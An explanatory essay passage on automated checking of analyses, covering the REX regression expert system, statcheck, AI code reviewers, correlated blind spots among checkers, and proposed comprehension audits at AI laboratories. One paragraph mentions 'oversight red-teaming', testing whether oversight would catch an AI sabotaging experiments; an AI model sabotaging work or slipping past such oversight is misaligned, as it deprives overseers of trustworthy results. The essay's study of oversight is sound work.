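If software can build a model, it may also be able to check one, and it would then matter much less if people lost their skill at checking models. A program can read every line of a pipeline and every log entry, which few reviewers have time to do. The idea dates from the 1980s, when statisticians tried to put their own judgement into software called expert systems so that untrained people could use statistical packages without serious mistakes.

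### An expert system for regression

William Gale and Daryl Pregibon built one of the first expert systems for statistics, REX (Regression Expert), at AT&T Bell Laboratories. A Bell Labs abstract, *Artificial Intelligence and Statistics* (1986), describes the intended users as people who could not use existing software safely because they didn't know how real data differ from textbook examples.

Gale describes how REX worked in *Statistical applications of artificial intelligence and knowledge engineering*. The user supplied measurements of two variables and had to know already that the problem called for regression. REX started with a straight line and the ordinary method of fitting it. It looked for oddities in each variable, then checked whether the relationship was linear, then examined the residuals. When an assumption failed, REX looked for a change to the data, the model or the fitting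 method that would fix the problem, and suggested it to the user. It could show a graph or explain a term at any point. It stopped when it had solved every problem or found one it could not fix, and printed a four-page report in English. Gale compares the process to medicine, with failed assumptions as diseases, test results as symptoms and changes to the data as treatments.

Decades later, the Dutch PhD students mostly skipped these checks when they used SPSS, so a program like REX might have helped them. It would probably also have flagged the 32-day stay among the six hospital patients. But it could not have established whether that patient was waiting for a care home place, which might determine whether the stay belongs in the analysis.

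REX never had any real users. Peng (2013), in *(Back to) The Future of Statistical Software #futureofstats*, quotes what Pregibon told the 1991 forum on statistical software. Statisticians who watched REX disliked it because they would have done the analysis differently. Other people loved it, but "they did not want the system--they wanted answers". If Pregibon was right about them, few would have read the explanations meant to teach them.

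Pregibon thought the main obstacle was context, meaning knowledge of the subject, which was even harder to put into software than statistical methods. In the National Research Council's *Afternoon Discussion* (1991), Keith Muller said that people often bring a statistician the wrong question. Pregibon agreed emphatically, and said that recognising the real problem was among the hardest parts of an analysis. REX began work only after someone had identified that problem. In a statement for the same forum, R. Clifton Bailey added that expert systems can prevent the incorrect use of a procedure, but someone still has to ask whether the procedure is useful.

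Other systems tried to get the context from their users or builders. STATPATH used a series of questions to find a suitable technique. Its builders worked hard on the wording but still thought that non-statisticians would not fully understand it, much as Wood found in the 1990s. RX, a medical system, contained a few hundred medical concepts and could list other factors that might explain an apparent link between a drug and a symptom. But it covered only one database, and its builder had used the records of 500 lupus patients. Extending such systems by hand would have been slow. Gale estimated that the statistical literature filled 1,000 library shelves, each holding 30 volumes of a million bits. A good programmer could write about a million bits a year, so encoding all of it would have taken one programmer 30,000 years.

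Gale expected several commercial systems within ten years, though none of the systems in the review had passed the demonstration stage. By 1991, Pregibon gave some credit to two commercial packages, saying their makers had been successful "where I was not". These packages had a more modest feature, which offered the user a sensible next step from whatever was on the screen.

### Recomputing p-values

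Statcheck, the program that found inconsistent p-values in half of psychology articles, has spread further than REX, probably because it attempts much less. It reads results in the standard format of the American Psychological Association (APA) and recalculates each p-value from the other numbers. For a t-test, the calculation is

p = 2 × P(T > |t|)

where t is the reported statistic and T is a random draw from the t distribution with the reported degrees of freedom. The examples below come from Böschen (2024), in *statcheck is flawed by design and no valid spell checker*.

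| Printed result | Recalculated p-value | What statcheck reports |
|---|---|---|
| t(12) = 2.3, p < .05 | 0.040 | Consistent |
| r(12) = .34, p = .56 | 0.234 | Inconsistent, but not significant either way |
| F(1, 23) = 4.5, p = .23 | 0.045 | Inconsistent, and the result is significant after all |

Statcheck cannot identify which of the numbers is wrong. Michèle Nuijten, who developed it with Sacha Epskamp, gives two examples in the Association for Psychological Science's *The Integrity of Psychological Research*, a podcast interview. An author who types a t-value of 1.5 instead of 10.5 seems to have made a disastrous error, though the conclusion is fine. An author who reports a p-value of 0.06 as below 0.05 is only slightly off, but may have done it on purpose to get published. Someone has to check the original output to find out which number is wrong.

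*Implementing statcheck during peer review is related to a steep decline* (2024) compared two psychology journals that introduced statcheck into peer review with two similar journals that did not. It covered more than 7,000 articles and 147,000 results from before and after the change. Inconsistent p-values and errors that changed whether a result was significant both declined much faster in the journals that used statcheck. The journals were not chosen at random, so other reforms may explain some of the difference, and the study counted only errors that statcheck can read. The result is still more encouraging than that of the PLOS ONE trial, where asking authors for a checklist clearly improved one item out of 38.

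Researchers disagree about how many errors statcheck misses. Nature's *‘Spell-Checker for Statistics’ Reduces Errors in the Psychology Literature* reports that it is right more than 95% of the time. Böschen cites a reanalysis by Schmidt that found it detected only 52% of errors. Both figures can be true. If 100 of 1,000 results are wrong and a checker finds 52 of them without any false alarms, it is right about 952 results, or 95%. Böschen also shows that statcheck skips results that depart slightly from APA format, such as by using a semicolon instead of a comma.

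Böschen's more serious objection is that statcheck may flag a paper that properly corrects for multiple tests, but will pass one that should have made the correction and didn't. If an author runs ten tests and corrects the p-values, for example, the corrected values no longer match the test statistics, which can trigger a warning. A reviewer who treats a clean statcheck report as approval of the statistics could therefore favour the worse paper.

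Language models can read results in more formats, but checks that need context are still harder. In a student thesis, Pleunes built an AI version of statcheck that worked well enough for practical use, but an AI version of another check, GRIM, did not. GRIM tests whether a reported average is possible. If 20 people answer a question in whole numbers, their average must be a multiple of 0.05, so a reported average of 3.47 must be an error. The calculation is simple, but the AI had to find the average and the sample size in different parts of the paper and work out whether people had answered in whole numbers, and it often failed.

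Nuijten points out that any peer reviewer could spot the errors Statcheck finds, but reviewers generally don't. Automating this check therefore erodes little expertise, provided that reviewers use the time it saves to look for other faults.

### What AI reviewers catch

AI reviewers can attempt much broader checks. Anthropic ran its automated Claude reviewer over past changes to its code and found that it would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai, the company's chat service. Its engineers had missed all of these bugs, so catching a third of them would be a real gain. But each bug had caused an incident that someone noticed, so the result is weak evidence of how well the reviewer would catch silent failures. A reviewer can also catch many bugs but raise too many false alarms to be useful, as did the language-model reviewer that Luo and colleagues tested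 on research projects.

Whether such a reviewer improves oversight depends on how people respond to it. Suppose people review every model and catch 60% of the faulty ones, and an AI reviewer then catches a third of whatever they miss. The combined detection rate is

0.6 + 0.4 × 1/3 = 0.73

Now suppose people relax because they know the AI will look too, and their own detection rate falls to 40%. The combined rate is

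0.4 + 0.6 × 1/3 = 0.60

The organisation now does only as well as it did without the AI, and it will do worse if people's detection rate falls any further. These numbers are invented, and a better AI reviewer could make up for a much larger decline. One that caught 80% of what people missed would bring the combined rate to 80% even if people caught nothing.

AI reviewers are improving fast. Anthropic cites CORE-Bench, which tests whether an AI can reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data. Success rates rose from about 20% in 2024 to nearly 100% fifteen months later. This could remove an obstacle to checking research, since two journal editors needed 13 months to work through 12 papers. However, reproducing a result does not show that it is right, because a model with a data leak will produce the same inflated score on every run.

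Anthropic also reports that Claude Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious security flaws in important software within weeks, so many that fixing them became the bottleneck. A tester can often confirm a security flaw by demonstrating a working attack. Many modelling faults are harder to confirm. For example, no similar demonstration can prove that readmission is a poor measure of what a hospital cares about.

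### When two checkers miss the same faults

A second checker helps only if it catches faults that the first one misses. Suppose two checkers each miss 20% of faults. If their misses are independent, both miss 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%. If they miss the same faults, 20% still get through and the second checker adds nothing. More generally, the share that both miss is

m² + ρ × m × (1 − m)

where m is the share that each one misses and ρ is the correlation between their misses.

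| Correlation between misses | Share of faults both miss |
|---|---|
| 0 | 4% |
| 0.25 | 8% |
| 0.5 | 12% |
| 1 | 20% |

Two copies of the same AI model have the same training, so they probably share many blind spots. Asking a second copy to review the first one's work, as the OpenAI researcher roon describes, may help less than its detection rate suggests. Claude would have caught a third of past bugs, but that figure may also be a poor guide to what it will catch now, because engineers wrote much of the older code and Claude now writes most of the code it reviews.

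Using a different company's model might lower the correlation but won't remove it, because some faults are hard for everyone. Suppose two checkers each catch every fault in the easier half and miss 40% of the harder half. Each misses 20% overall. Even if their misses have nothing else in common, both checkers will miss 8% of faults, rather than the 4% expected if their misses were independent. People share blind spots too. Two published critiques of a civil war paper both overlooked its data leak.

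Because reviewers' findings can overlap, a weak human reviewer can add more than a second copy of a strong AI reviewer. If the AI finds 80 of 100 faults, a second copy that finds the same 80 adds nothing, while a person who finds only a quarter of the remaining 20 adds five. People who know the hospital are the most likely to help, because they can spot faults that can't be found by reading code.

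To discover blind spots that checkers share, someone has to test them on faults whose location is already known. Comparing the checkers' reports won't reveal these blind spots, because if two checkers find the same 80 out of 100 faults, their reports will agree completely and give no sign of the other 20. Bodkin and colleagues describe a version of this testing that Chan and colleagues call "oversight red-teaming", in which a company tests whether its oversight systems would catch an AI that was trying to sabotage experiments.

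Designing such tests takes the expertise that automation might erode. A few specialists could design them for everyone, as they can for statistical packages, but they would have to repeat the tests whenever a new model came out. Because they could plant only faults they had thought of, an AI reviewer might pass their tests and still do badly on real work, as the brain-imaging packages did on real scans.

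A checker also can't compare a model with a purpose that nobody has stated. If a hospital asks for a model of readmission, a checker can confirm that the model predicts readmission, but it can't tell from the code whether the staff really want to find the patients who would benefit most from a phone call. Language models have an advantage over REX here because they are trained on a great deal of text about hospitals. A good one may raise the question of whether readmission is the right target, and may even have learned that hospitals usually finalise diagnosis codes after discharge. But someone at the hospital still has to understand the question well enough to answer it.

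### Examining the people responsible

Bodkin and colleagues propose that leading AI laboratories use comprehension audits to check whether people understand the work they have approved. In an audit, independent experts question the people responsible for a piece of AI research, much as examiners question a doctoral student. The work might be an experiment and its conclusions, a new dataset or a change to how a model is trained. The people who directed it and accepted the results have to answer for all of it, even though it may include hundreds of changes that agents wrote.

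The auditors would work inside the laboratory for months. They would choose work that is important or shows signs of poor review, or choose it at random. They would study the code, results and records before telling the team, then call a meeting of perhaps 90 minutes at short notice. Contributors could use software to find and display their work but not to answer questions. They would also have to say if they had learned something only after the work was finished, since the audit tests what they understood when they approved it.

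The team is examined as a group, and at least one member must be able to answer each important question. Contributors must thoroughly understand the design, code and process, and have good familiarity with the findings and how they were analysed. They do not have to explain a neural network's internal behaviour, because often nobody can.

| Result | Reason | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | Someone could answer adequately on every aspect | None, though auditors may recommend improvements |
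| Conditional pass | There was a gap in a less critical area, or a key person had recently left | A manager must close the gap by a deadline |
| Failure | There was one critical gap, or a pattern of gaps in something important | The laboratory pauses any release that depends on the work, including for internal use |
| Unable to assess | The meeting did not happen in time | The same pause applies until it does |

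A pause after a failure would last until the auditors confirmed that the team had fixed the problem. The team could appeal to a review board, but the pause would continue during the appeal. After repeated failures, the laboratory would suspend the unit's right to release anything and withdraw the affected releases. Individuals would not face discipline or worse performance reviews.

In the readmission example, an agent dropped every stay with no recorded weight. An auditor could ask the team how many stays the final model had learned from, and why. A team that had read the code would know that the agent had dropped 97% of the stays, but a team that had read only the summary might not.

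An audit would be less useful against faults that a team doesn't recognise as faults. Under the proposed rules, an error of scientific judgement does not count as a failure of understanding, although auditors should mention it in their recommendations. The political scientists whose models had data leakage could probably have explained exactly how they had filled in their missing values, so they might have passed. The audits would mainly catch people who had stopped following the work because they had too much to review or had come to rely on the agent. They would be less likely to catch the mistakes of people who had never learned what leakage is, unless the auditor noticed the leak.

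### How many audits it takes

Auditors can examine only a small sample of a laboratory's work. Suppose a share f of all the work would fail an audit. If auditors choose at random, the chance that one audit finds no failure is 1 − f, and the chance that n audits all find none is (1 − f)ⁿ. To have a probability P of finding at least one failure, they need

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ ≥ P

and so

n ≥ ln(1 − P) / ln(1 − f)

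If a quarter of the work would fail and the auditors want a 99% chance of finding a failure, this gives 4.605 / 0.2877 = 16.01, which rounds up to 17. Bodkin and colleagues give these numbers:

| Share of work that would fail | Audits for a 50% chance | Audits for a 90% chance | Audits for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |

The calculation assumes that failures are independent. In practice they may cluster in a few overloaded teams, so auditors who drew most of their sample from other teams could miss them. The calculation also assumes that auditors recognise every failure. If they recognised only 80%, a true failure rate of 25% would look like 20%, and they would need 21 audits instead of 17.

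If 17 random audits find no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as 16%, using a 95% confidence limit. If 1% of the work would fail, auditors would need 459 random audits for a 99% chance of finding a failure, which would take more than four years at two audits a week. Random audits can therefore reveal a widespread loss of understanding, but they cannot certify that any particular piece of unaudited work is safe. Auditors could find rarer problems sooner by concentrating on work with warning signs, such as large changes with few review comments, but these calculations would then no longer apply because they assume random sampling.

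### Objections to the audits

Contributors might cram for the meeting or get an AI to prepare their answers. Short notice and follow-up questions should make this harder. Bodkin and colleagues describe an invented case, drafted by Claude, in which a team answers questions about the overall design well and fails only when the auditors follow up. Cramming might still help, since people who study their own code may find a fault in it.

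Auditors may also be reluctant to fail a company that pays them or controls their access. Bodkin and colleagues would prefer external auditors who work under a legal mandate and whom the company does not choose. But few independent organisations have the necessary expertise, and there are few leading laboratories to hire them, so real independence may be hard to achieve.

Another objection is that human understanding may not be worth protecting if AI reviewers become better at finding faults. Bodkin and colleagues reply that no one has proved AI review adequate. No one has proved human review adequate either, and the data scientists in Kaur and colleagues' experiment noticed only a quarter of the faults in their data. A laboratory could test human and AI reviewers on the same planted faults and compare which ones each misses. If people added almost nothing to what the AI found, the case for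 auditing their understanding would be much weaker, though someone would still have to decide what the models are for.

The prospect of an audit might improve oversight even of work that auditors never examine. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment by Mosier and others, in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and showed less automation bias. It is unknown whether a small chance of an audit would have the same effect on a busy engineer.

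No laboratory has tried comprehension audits. OpenAI and Anthropic have agreed to give independent evaluators access similar to that of employees, but neither has agreed to let them test what its staff understand. Bodkin and colleagues suggest a three-month pilot with at least two auditors and 22 audits, which would give a 90% chance of finding at least one failure if a tenth of the work would fail. The pilot would take about 150 hours of staff time and 1,000 hours of auditors' time. Two auditors would grade each team independently to see whether their grades agreed.

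If the pilot found few gaps, that could mean that staff understood their work well or that the audits were poor at detecting ignorance. Bodkin and colleagues acknowledge that their pilot could not show which was true. A laboratory could test the audits by including some harmless changes that staff had deliberately approved without reading. A good audit should find that staff do not understand those changes.
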